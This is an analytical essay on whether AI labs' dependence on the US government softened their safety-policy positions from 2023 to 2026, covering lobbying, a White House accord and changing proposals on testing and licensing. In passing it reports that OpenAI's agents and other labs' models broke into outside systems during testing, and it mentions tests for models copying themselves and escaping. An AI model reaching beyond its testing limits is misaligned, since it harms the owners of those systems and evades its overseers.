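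The wider Public First network spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. The two rival networks spent over $20 million on the Bores primary alone, then mostly stayed out of close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the rival networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told him the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

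### Lobbying

Federal lobbying disclosures give totals for each company every quarter. The table shows spending in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | Nearly 2 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The first column comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and the second from a later Axios newsletter. For the third quarter, the Anthropic and OpenAI figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Meta's from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying that quarter. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the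 year and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years.

Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose almost sixfold from $360,000 in early 2025, while its relations with the administration got worse. Its lobbyists discussed defence procurement, supply-chain risk and export controls, and met officials from the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. A company in trouble with the government is likely to lobby more, and lobbying is normal under any president. The amounts are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it earned in the third quarter.

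Lobbying disclosures list topics but not what a lobbyist said about them, so they don't show whether Anthropic made the same arguments in private as in public, or milder ones. Much lobbying is aimed at Congress, and companies use it to ask for things, so it is misleading to treat it as a gift to the White House. OpenAI, for instance, lobbied for antitrust protection so that competing labs could share information.

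### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
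2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord sets no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding".

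A voluntary accord helped both sides. Five weeks before the midterms, Trump could show worried voters that he was acting on AI safety without asking Congress for a law or abandoning his promise of light regulation. The companies could show that they were acting too, with little extra effort, since they already tested their own models. They can also cite the accord when a legislature proposes something stricter. But outside audits and board oversight could expose problems, so the accord may do some good even if both sides signed for political reasons.

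The accord is weak evidence of submission. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had made comparable voluntary promises to Biden's White House in 2023, including outside testing of their models, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) publicised another company's commitment. The companies also did not have to stop asking for legislation. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei had called in June for mandatory independent testing and for government power to stop dangerous releases. Anthropic was still circulating a draft bill with binding federal rules in October, after it had signed the accord.

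### What the government needs from the labs

The government depends on the labs too. Officials want the best models for defence, intelligence and cybersecurity, and the president wants to claim credit for American leadership in AI and the investment it brings. Punishing a lab can therefore hurt the government, especially when it relies heavily on that lab's models.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the clearest example. The Pentagon kept using Claude after the talks failed, and in April government users were among the first to get Mythos Preview even though Anthropic was suing the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Anthropic also kept agencies informed about its newest models during the dispute, which gave officials a practical reason to keep talking to a company that others in the administration had called "woke".

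This leverage has limits. The government needs at least one excellent supplier, but not necessarily a particular one, and OpenAI had a comparable model and its own Pentagon agreement. The labs would have more leverage if they acted together, but they compete for the same contracts. Access to officials also did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting Anthropic's models in June.

Investment gives the labs less leverage than its size suggests. A company that needs the computing power and has already signed contracts for a data centre can't easily make a credible threat to cancel it. Moving abroad wouldn't end a lab's dependence on the US government either, because it would still need American chips and, in many countries, a licence to import them. Companies have more choice over whether to let the president announce a project or take credit for it, and refusing him would do them little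 harm unless he held it against them.

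## What the companies told the government, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's position on safety regulation has changed more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful AI models. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for voluntary testing and protection from state laws, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules. Anthropic supported some binding rules in both 2024 and 2025. Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill before Trump returned to office, and after his return they wanted federal law to override state laws.

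These statements are hard to compare because the companies were answering different questions. The 2023 Senate hearing was about how to oversee AI. In February 2025 the White House requested comments on how to sustain American dominance in AI and avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", according to NITRD, the federal research programme that published the request. A company responding to that would naturally write about burdens, even if it still wanted safety rules. A company's change of position on the same proposal is therefore better evidence of softening than a change of emphasis.

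The table compares companies' positions on six issues. The 2024 entries come from a lobbying review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. The March 2025 entries for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta come from their submissions, as quoted in *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study. The table omits these four companies' statements from 2023, autumn 2025 and 2026, and Microsoft's from 2024. A dash means that these sources report no clear position, though the company may have stated one elsewhere.

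| Company and date | Licence or approval before release | Mandatory testing | Transparency duties | Liability | Preemption | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | For: "licensing or registration requirements" | For, "prior to release" | For: "publication of evaluation results" | — | — | AI "can go quite wrong" |
| OpenAI, 2024 | — | Against SB 1047's outside evaluations | Against SB 1047's incident reporting | — | — | — |
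| OpenAI, March 2025 | — | Testing "purely voluntary and optional" | — | Wanted "liability protections" | For companies that volunteer | Hacking and weapons |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | "Disastrous", on one account | "Disastrous", on another account | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | — | Voluntary, with rewards | — | Wanted "liability protections" | For companies that volunteer | Weapons |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Evaluator "not to approve or block deployments" | For, once the evaluator is ready | For: safety plans, test findings, incident reports | No "blanket safe harbors" | For, alongside federal safety rules | "Loss-of-control scenarios", hacking, weapons |
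| OpenAI, September 2026 | — | For: "common testing" | For: "clear incident-reporting rules" | — | States should act until Congress does | Self-improving AI |
| Anthropic, 2024 | — | Cautious support for the amended SB 1047 | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | — | "Should be required to test", if evidence shows grave risks | — | — | — | "Critical national security risks" |
| Google, 2024 | — | Against SB 1047's evaluations | — | — | Preferred federal action | — |
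| Google, March 2025 | — | — | "Model cards and technical reports", without trade secrets | — | For, on laws affecting frontier models | — |
| Microsoft, March 2025 | — | Preferred voluntary frameworks | — | — | — | — |
| Meta, 2024 | — | Against SB 1047's risk assessments | — | — | Preferred rules aligned with federal policy | — |
| Meta, March 2025 | — | — | — | — | For, to avoid an "unworkable regulatory environment" | — |

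### Before Trump's return

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of powerful models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he wanted the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a certain capability level. Under his proposal, developers would also have to test their models internally and externally before release. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) adds that he proposed a US or global agency. He told Senator John Kennedy that a model should have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping, and that independent experts should audit compliance.

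OpenAI was already doing some of this. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said the company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release. He said outside experts had tested whether it would produce disinformation or information about weapons, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested its ability to act autonomously. Mandatory testing would therefore have been a smaller burden for OpenAI than for a competitor that did none, but a licence that an agency could revoke would still have been a serious constraint.

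In Europe that year, OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations under the EU's AI Act unless someone adapted them for specific uses. It also tried to delay transparency requirements and limit liability. Google and Meta lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models too, and Meta wanted exemptions for open-source ones.

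OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels did not directly contradict Altman's testimony, because the licences he proposed would have applied only above a threshold of capability. But the testimony alone is a misleading baseline for OpenAI's position in 2023, because the company was asking for strict oversight of some future models while resisting a law that was about to cover its existing ones.

In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. The company also warned that the bill could drive advanced research abroad. Google and Meta opposed it too and wanted rules consistent with federal policy.

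Anthropic first objected to parts of the bill, and legislators softened several of its main provisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the decision was tough but that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though the bill's outside evaluation resembled the independent audits that Altman had recommended to Kennedy a year earlier. Joe Biden was still president when OpenAI opposed the bill, so fear of the Trump administration can't explain why the company's position began to change. But a company can support federal oversight and oppose a state version, and Altman had asked for a national or global agency.

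The Future of Life Institute's review is useful for finding such positions but less reliable for measuring them. It covers seven companies' lobbying on the EU's AI Act, US state laws and preemption. The institute links to letters and press reports but gives no rule for what counts as support or opposition. It also attributes some trade groups' positions to their members. For example, its evidence that Google and Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act consists of letters and statements from groups linked to them. A member may disagree with its trade group, or use the group to say something it would rather not say itself.

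The institute also records Anthropic as opposing preemption in 2025. The single entry for "preemption" doesn't show that the company objected to the moratorium on state AI laws, not to every form of preemption.

### The Action Plan submissions

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI answered the White House's request for comments. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, run by the Commerce Department. Companies could share information about their models' risks and capabilities. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts, and liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, and acknowledged that only Congress could preempt state law.

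Insurance Journal (2025) described the proposal as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. OpenAI was openly offering the government a trade, but it concerned testing rather than criticism and was open to companies of all sizes. An implicit bargain would have neither feature. Still, the scheme could have made companies more dependent on officials' goodwill, because participants would have wanted to keep the intelligence and contracts.

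Lehane still addressed safety. He asked the government to coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models, and mentioned hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But participation would have been voluntary, whereas Altman's 2023 plan would have required tests and a licence before release.

Anthropic went further in its submission that month. In a passage quoted by Carvão and colleagues, it said that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". It also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI two months earlier, so Anthropic was defending part of his predecessor's approach.

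Anthropic based its case on national security, which was likely to appeal to Trump's officials. This may be a form of restraint, since it left less room for risks that do not involve a foreign enemy. But lobbyists choose arguments that suit their readers under any administration, and Anthropic still asked for a binding requirement.

Google and Meta both asked for preemption. Google also wanted rules to reflect how an AI system is used, because an error in an autocomplete feature matters less than one in an emergency room. It supported publishing information about models but wanted to protect trade secrets. Meta concentrated on open models and opposed export controls on their weights. Microsoft said broad adoption of AI depended on trust, and asked for proper funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. The five companies gave different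 answers to the same request from the same administration.

### What the Harvard study measured

The government published 10,068 comments on the Action Plan. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of them closely, including those of 16 large technology companies, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to classify the rest. They asked the model to give each comment up to two of six labels:

- accelerationist, for those who put speed and deregulation first;
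- responsible AI advocate, for those who stress fairness and accountability;
- open AI innovator;
- safety advocate, for those most worried about long-term and catastrophic risks;
- public interest AI, for those focused on rights and public welfare; and
- national security hawk.

The study removed 485 comments as off-topic, vague or unserious, which left 9,583. Only 16 came from large technology companies and 249 from smaller ones or venture capital firms. The other 9,318 came from what the study calls civil society, a group that included individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry.

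Carvão and colleagues found that the industry mostly favoured American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about how to achieve them. They put OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists. Microsoft and IBM emphasised trust and documentation more, though they too preferred voluntary frameworks. Anthropic was the most vocal advocate of safety among the large companies. Civil society groups wanted more enforceable protections and were more willing to let states experiment.

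The study is good evidence that companies differed in March 2025, but one set of comments cannot show whether any company had changed. It was a working paper without formal review. The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the two models agreed on about 85% of the classifications by worldview. Both models could make the same mistake, so this measures consistency better than accuracy.

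The labels also work poorly for safety arguments made in the language of national security. The researchers told Gemini to label comments about American leadership, export controls or a global AI race as hawkish, and generally not to treat them as responsible AI even if they discussed risk. A company could therefore get a different label by changing its wording while making the same demands. The second label reduces this problem, and Anthropic counted as both a safety advocate and a hawk. But comparing what a company asked the government to require is a more useful test of whether dependence softens speech.

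### Altman on licensing, two years apart

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. In his most quoted answer, he said a proposal would be "disastrous", but accounts differ about which proposal he meant. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, writes that he rejected a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. TheZvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who understood Altman to be rejecting government approval before release.

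The distinction matters because a law could require a developer to test its model without giving officials the power to block the model. Altman had abandoned licensing on either reading. He had also abandoned mandatory testing if Lima-Strong is right, but may still have accepted it if Wildeford is. Another exchange slightly favours Wildeford's reading. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, assured Altman that nobody in the room was proposing "European-style pre-approval", according to Tech Brew (2025). His assurance suggests that approval was the idea under attack.

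On either account, Altman had reversed his position on licensing. In 2023, according to Wildeford, he had wanted an agency that could revoke a company's licence if it failed to meet safety standards. In 2025 he was also lukewarm about much weaker measures, saying of a proposal to have NIST set standards, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he suggested the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails itself.

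Altman still supported some regulation. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". He also said that people want products that are generally safe, and later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But he told Schatz that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could "go too far".

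The audience had also changed. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and the hearing as focused on beating China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, opened it by attacking Biden's approach as paternalistic and saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported it. Altman then put aside his planned opening, said that Cruz had inspired him, and told a story about growing up during the internet boom, adding, "I don't want to live in Europe either."

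Altman seems to have adapted his testimony to his audience. Cruz did not control export licences or federal sites, but Altman still had reason to please him because Cruz's committee would handle much of any federal AI law. A comment in TheZvi's account similarly suggests that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Microsoft's president and the heads of AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave also asked for light regulation that day.

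OpenAI had a great deal at stake with the executive branch too. Later that month, it and its partners announced Stargate UAE, which needed American chips. But Altman's answer was consistent with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 and its March 2025 submission. The change took at least a year, but comparing only his two Senate appearances makes it look like a sudden turn under Trump.

### The autumn 2025 request

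In autumn 2025 the White House asked which federal regulations were holding AI back. Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI on 27 October, writing mostly about energy. On safety, he again proposed, as he had in March, that companies volunteering for tests by CAISI, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, should get liability protections such as preemption of state laws on frontier model safety.

He also wrote that federal rules "should not outpace consensus-based standards". He said any future rules should set objectives and leave companies to choose how to meet them, protect companies that follow recognised standards, and expire unless the government renews them. He asked for more staff and technical resources for CAISI and for annual reports on its work. But he wanted sensitive data that companies shared with it to be exempt from public-records requests.

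Some of the deregulation Lehane sought would have made safety testing easier. A company checking whether its model can help someone build a weapon may need an export licence before foreign staff can handle the results, so he asked for a general authorisation. He also asked the Justice Department to protect companies that test, under strict controls, whether their models can produce material involving child abuse. Counting a company's calls for less regulation is therefore a poor way to measure its interest in safety.

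In his letter, Lehane did not mention AI systems escaping human control. This is only weak evidence that he was holding back, because the White House had asked about regulatory barriers and he did discuss weapons risks. He praised the AI Action Plan and several other administration policies, as companies seeking favourable rules often do.

Meanwhile, OpenAI presented European rules differently to different governments. In its August letter urging California to accept compliance with European arrangements, OpenAI (2025) called itself the first US AI company to announce that it would sign the EU's code of practice. Two months later, Lehane asked the White House to have CAISI help guard against "burdensome international regulations". The two letters don't contradict each other, since a company can accept one European code and oppose stricter rules elsewhere, but in each OpenAI described foreign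 regulation in the way that suited its request.

### OpenAI's return to mandatory rules

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews of new models, OpenAI published a plan for a binding federal system. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, whether or not their developers volunteered. Large developers would also have to:

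- assess severe risks and publish their safety plans;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report critical safety incidents;
- protect unreleased models from theft; and
- protect employees who report dangers.

The plan reversed several of OpenAI's positions from the previous October. The company now wanted mandatory testing instead of rewards for companies that volunteered, and opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. It still wanted federal law to preempt state laws on frontier safety, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. It also gave much more attention to loss of control and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

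OpenAI's proposal only partly returned to Altman's 2023 position. Under it, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Amodei called that month for the government to have the power to stop dangerous releases. By the summer of 2026, both companies wanted mandatory testing, but they disagreed about what should follow a bad result.

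The plan also depended on CAISI, which was not ready. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, argued that the listed obligations had to happen in sequence and had prerequisites the blueprint did not state. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem by proposing that mandatory evaluations begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Congress would first have to give the centre permanent legal authority and enough money. OpenAI could therefore support the requirement without expecting to face it soon, although duties such as audits and incident reports would not have needed to wait for CAISI.

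TheZvi was more impressed, writing in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it exceeded expectations by a lot, but warning that the details of implementation mattered. The White House had little reason to take offence. OpenAI was asking for more than Trump had ordered, but its announcement *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the next day, called his order "another important step forward".

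In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's law on transparency and incident reporting. Fortune (2026) described this as a break with the assumption that companies always want fewer rules. One proposal would require developers to notify another organisation promptly in writing if their models break into its systems during development or testing. OpenAI's own agents had recently caused such incidents, so the company could expect the requirement to apply to itself.

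### The September call and the response

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connected the call to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and noted that other developers' models had also reached outside systems during testing.

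Lehane also wrote that governments should agree on when AI development ought to slow or stop. He wanted safety standards to take priority if developers could not meet them without slowing progress in capabilities. He said OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard, and would begin developing voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support".

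His treatment of the states had changed most. In March 2025 he had told the White House that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation and help China. He now wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, a position at odds with Trump's order against state AI laws. He endorsed four California bills:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Designate independent organisations to assess AI risks |
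| AB 1405 | Register AI auditors and set standards for them |
| SB 1119 | Require protections for young users of companion chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards |

Lehane said that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could not affect any vote there, though it could still have influenced the governor. Lehane still preferred federal assessment to California's version.

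The September post did not mention Trump, whereas OpenAI's submission of March 2025 opened with a quotation from him. Lehane disagreed with the president's policy on state laws without criticising him or his officials. This may have been tact, but he was addressing Congress and had no particular need to discuss the White House.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that OpenAI wanted the requirements to apply to its competitors as well as itself. It also described the proposal as close to the system the EU had just agreed to scale back. OpenAI had itself lobbied Brussels to weaken its rules in 2023.

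Critics often accuse companies that ask for regulation of trying to keep out smaller rivals. Lehane tried to answer this charge by limiting the rules to the few well-funded labs that build the most capable systems, and exempting start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed using safety rules to restrict open models. These limits would protect most small companies, but a challenger would face the same costs as OpenAI once its models became capable enough. Whether the proposal would favour OpenAI depends on where Congress sets the threshold and how much the audits cost.

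## Do the shifts follow dependence, or something else?

OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, voluntary testing in 2025 and mandatory testing in 2026. It needed more from the government in 2025 than in 2023, which fits the claim that dependence softens what companies say. But it still needed a great deal in 2026, when it asked for stricter rules again. The companies' size, their models' abilities and the balance of power in Washington also changed over those years, and any of these could partly explain the shifts.

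### What public statements can measure

A policy submission partly reflects the question asked. The White House's 2025 request listed data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement among its topics, as well as burdensome rules, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Anthropic answered the same request by asking for mandatory testing, so the question alone doesn't explain why OpenAI proposed voluntary testing.

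Companies also adapt their wording to their reader. Tech Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in its 15-page submission, and Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) quotes a passage that begins "OpenAI agrees with the Trump Administration". A company gives up almost nothing by using such phrases. A study that counted them would find a great deal of deference, but it might find little if it instead compared what companies wanted the law to require.

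Silence is harder to code, because a company may omit a subject out of fear, lack of space or lack of interest. A researcher could count an omission only if the company had raised the subject before, the question left room for it, and a similar company raised it when asked the same question. This rule would exclude many omissions not caused by fear, but it would also miss a company that had always been too afraid to raise the subject.

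*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared letters about the AI Action Plan with the final plan using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. The similarity between companies' letters and the plan doesn't show whether officials listened to companies or companies told officials what they already wanted to hear.

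*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) deals better with the problem that companies answer different questions. The researchers studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, and checked the results against 101 hand-labelled comments. Their statistical model adjusted for each comment's length, the organisation that wrote it and the request it answered. At equal length, civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses.

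The same design could measure positions instead of citations and add a variable for what each company needed from the government at the time. But adjusting for each request would also remove any restraint that all companies showed in answering it. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. Similarly, a company's agreement with the White House does not by itself prove that the company gave in to pressure.

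Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles by hand and found 249 instances of tactics that help industry influence regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common arguments. They describe the study as mainly descriptive and say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. News articles are also weak evidence of restraint, since reporters rarely learn of a criticism that a company deleted.

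Whether people or machines do the coding, researchers need to know how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In Carvão and colleagues' Harvard study of the Action Plan comments, two language models agreed on about 85% of worldview labels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be a respectable 0.70 if chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, but only 0.40 if most comments had the same label and chance would have produced 75%.

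*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores policy texts on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It sets out its criteria and weights so that others can dispute them. But such scores measure how much a text emphasizes each goal, not what a company wants the law to require.

### Rival explanations

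Each explanation in the table predicts something that the record can at least partly check.

| Explanation | Prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on approvals | The more dependent companies soften most, especially while approvals are pending | OpenAI fits in 2025; Anthropic does not |
| Sincere change of mind | A company gives reasons, repeats them to every audience and accepts some cost | Altman gave reasons in 2025; Anthropic delayed training a model in 2026 |
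| Commercial interest in fewer rules | Companies oppose costly rules under any president | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 under Biden |
| Competition with China | Companies want lighter rules at home and tight chip controls on China | OpenAI fits in March 2025; Anthropic wanted tight controls and mandatory tests |
| Pressure from investors | Companies avoid alarming statements around share sales | Anthropic called for binding limits both before and after its share sale |
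| New policy leaders | Positions change when the people in charge do | Chris Lehane wrote OpenAI's requests for voluntary rules and for mandatory ones |
| New evidence of risk | Calls for rules follow incidents and more capable models | Fits 2026 well, but not OpenAI's softening in 2025 |

Commercial interest is hard to test as an explanation because it can predict opposite positions. A lab may oppose rules because they cost money, or support them because they cost smaller rivals more. David Sacks made the second argument in late 2026, when he said Anthropic's proposals carried costs "that big labs can absorb". *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that industry can also use the charge of regulatory capture to defeat regulation. So the accusation is not evidence of a company's motive. A fair test would require stating in advance which rules a company would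 support if it only wanted profit, such as audits with high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms.

The China explanation accounts for the companies' arguments better than for their policy goals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their March 2025 proposals in terms of national security, according to Tech Brew. But OpenAI used the Chinese threat to argue for voluntary testing, while Anthropic used it to argue for mandatory testing.

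Personnel changes explain little of OpenAI's return to supporting mandatory rules, since Lehane and Altman held their posts throughout 2025 and 2026. Personnel changes could explain more of the earlier shift between the 2023 testimony and the 2025 submissions. Altman gave the testimony himself, but other people may have drafted the submissions, and a policy team can change a company's priorities even under the same chief executive.

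### Before the 2024 election

OpenAI, Google and Meta were already lobbying against binding rules in 2023 and 2024, before Trump won. Many of the arguments against early regulation were also common by then. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from 2024. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed SB 1047. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted to wait to regulate until researchers understood how AI's risks differed from those of existing computer systems. Lofgren and Newsom are Democrats, so a company could call regulation premature without courting Trump.

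Casper and colleagues compare this reasoning with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies once called for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison supports the commercial explanation, but it doesn't prove that AI companies have the same motives. They also warn against treating everyone who makes such arguments as one camp.

Altman's rejection of licensing is harder to date. About 18 of the 24 months between his two Senate appearances came before the election, so he could have changed his mind before then.

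The 2023 statements may also be a poor baseline because Biden's officials, who controlled chip licences too, favoured more oversight of AI. A company that wanted to please them had reason to sound keen on regulation. If it did, part of the later softening could be a return to what the company had thought all along. Microsoft was milder about Biden's chip rule while he was in office than five weeks after he left, which fits this pattern. Statements from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when OpenAI was smaller and needed less from Washington, would make a better baseline.

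### Did the more dependent companies move more?

The matrix below ranks six companies by how much they stood to lose in 2025 if officials refused them benefits that are granted company by company, such as licences, sites and contracts. The rankings are rough judgements.

| Company | Dependence in 2025 | Shift on safety rules, 2023–24 to 2025 | Shift from 2025 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: chips for the UAE, new sites | Softer: from licensing to voluntary tests | Stricter: mandatory tests |
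| Microsoft | High: licences for its UAE data centres | None clear | Stricter tone: its AI chief calls regulation unavoidable |
| xAI | High: its owner's federal contracts | None clear | Mixed: sued two states, but Musk backed slower development |
| Anthropic | Medium: defence contract; rents its computing power | Little | Stricter: wants government power to stop models |
| Google | Medium: chips for its cloud abroad; antitrust suits | Little | Stricter tone: the chair of Google DeepMind backs a global pact |
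| Meta | Medium: chips and permits, but can afford to wait | Little | None clear |

OpenAI and Microsoft both had a lot at stake. OpenAI softened its position most, which fits the hypothesis, but Microsoft did not clearly soften. Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024 and let xAI sue over Colorado's AI Act in 2026, but he did not necessarily change his mind, because SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk and the Colorado law dealt with discrimination.

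Six companies can prove little. Suppose three are highly dependent, three are less so, and only one softens. Even if dependence has no effect, there is a 50% chance that the company that softens is one of the highly dependent ones. If xAI counts as softening too, the chance that both are in that group is 3 in 15, or 20%. If all three highly dependent companies had softened and none of the others had, coincidence would produce that result 1 time in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The actual result is much weaker, and it changes if a reader ranks Google as highly dependent because of the antitrust suits.

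The matrix also can't separate the effect of dependence from that of growth, which also gave OpenAI more to lose from strict rules. Anthropic is a better comparison because its exposure changed suddenly. After the Pentagon and Commerce acted against it in the first half of 2026, it had more reason to seek officials' goodwill, but by November it was asking for stricter laws than in 2025. That counts against the hypothesis, although the matrix records only what companies asked for, not how politely they spoke about officials.

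### Different audiences

California provided a useful test in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both sent Governor Newsom proposals. On 18 September he had ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. The Russian news report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the two companies' proposals.

Anthropic proposed that the state's attorney general should be able to ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if independent assessors confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. It also wanted a state-run fund to pay the assessors, instead of developers paying them directly. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. It also proposed yearly audits, with separate technical assessments when serious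 risks appeared during training, testing or internal use.

Both companies were telling Washington much the same thing as California. The federal bill that Anthropic was circulating that month also relied on a court to approve blocking a dangerous model. OpenAI's federal plan of June 2026 included yearly audits and, like its California letter, left developers in charge of stopping their own systems. If fear of the White House had been limiting what either company asked for federally, one would expect that company to ask for clearly more in California, where the president had no direct say.

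The comparison covers only a period when both companies were already asking for strict rules. The evidence is thinner for 2025, when OpenAI's federal position was softest. OpenAI described European regulation more favourably to California than to the White House, but it asked both of them for relief from separate state rules.

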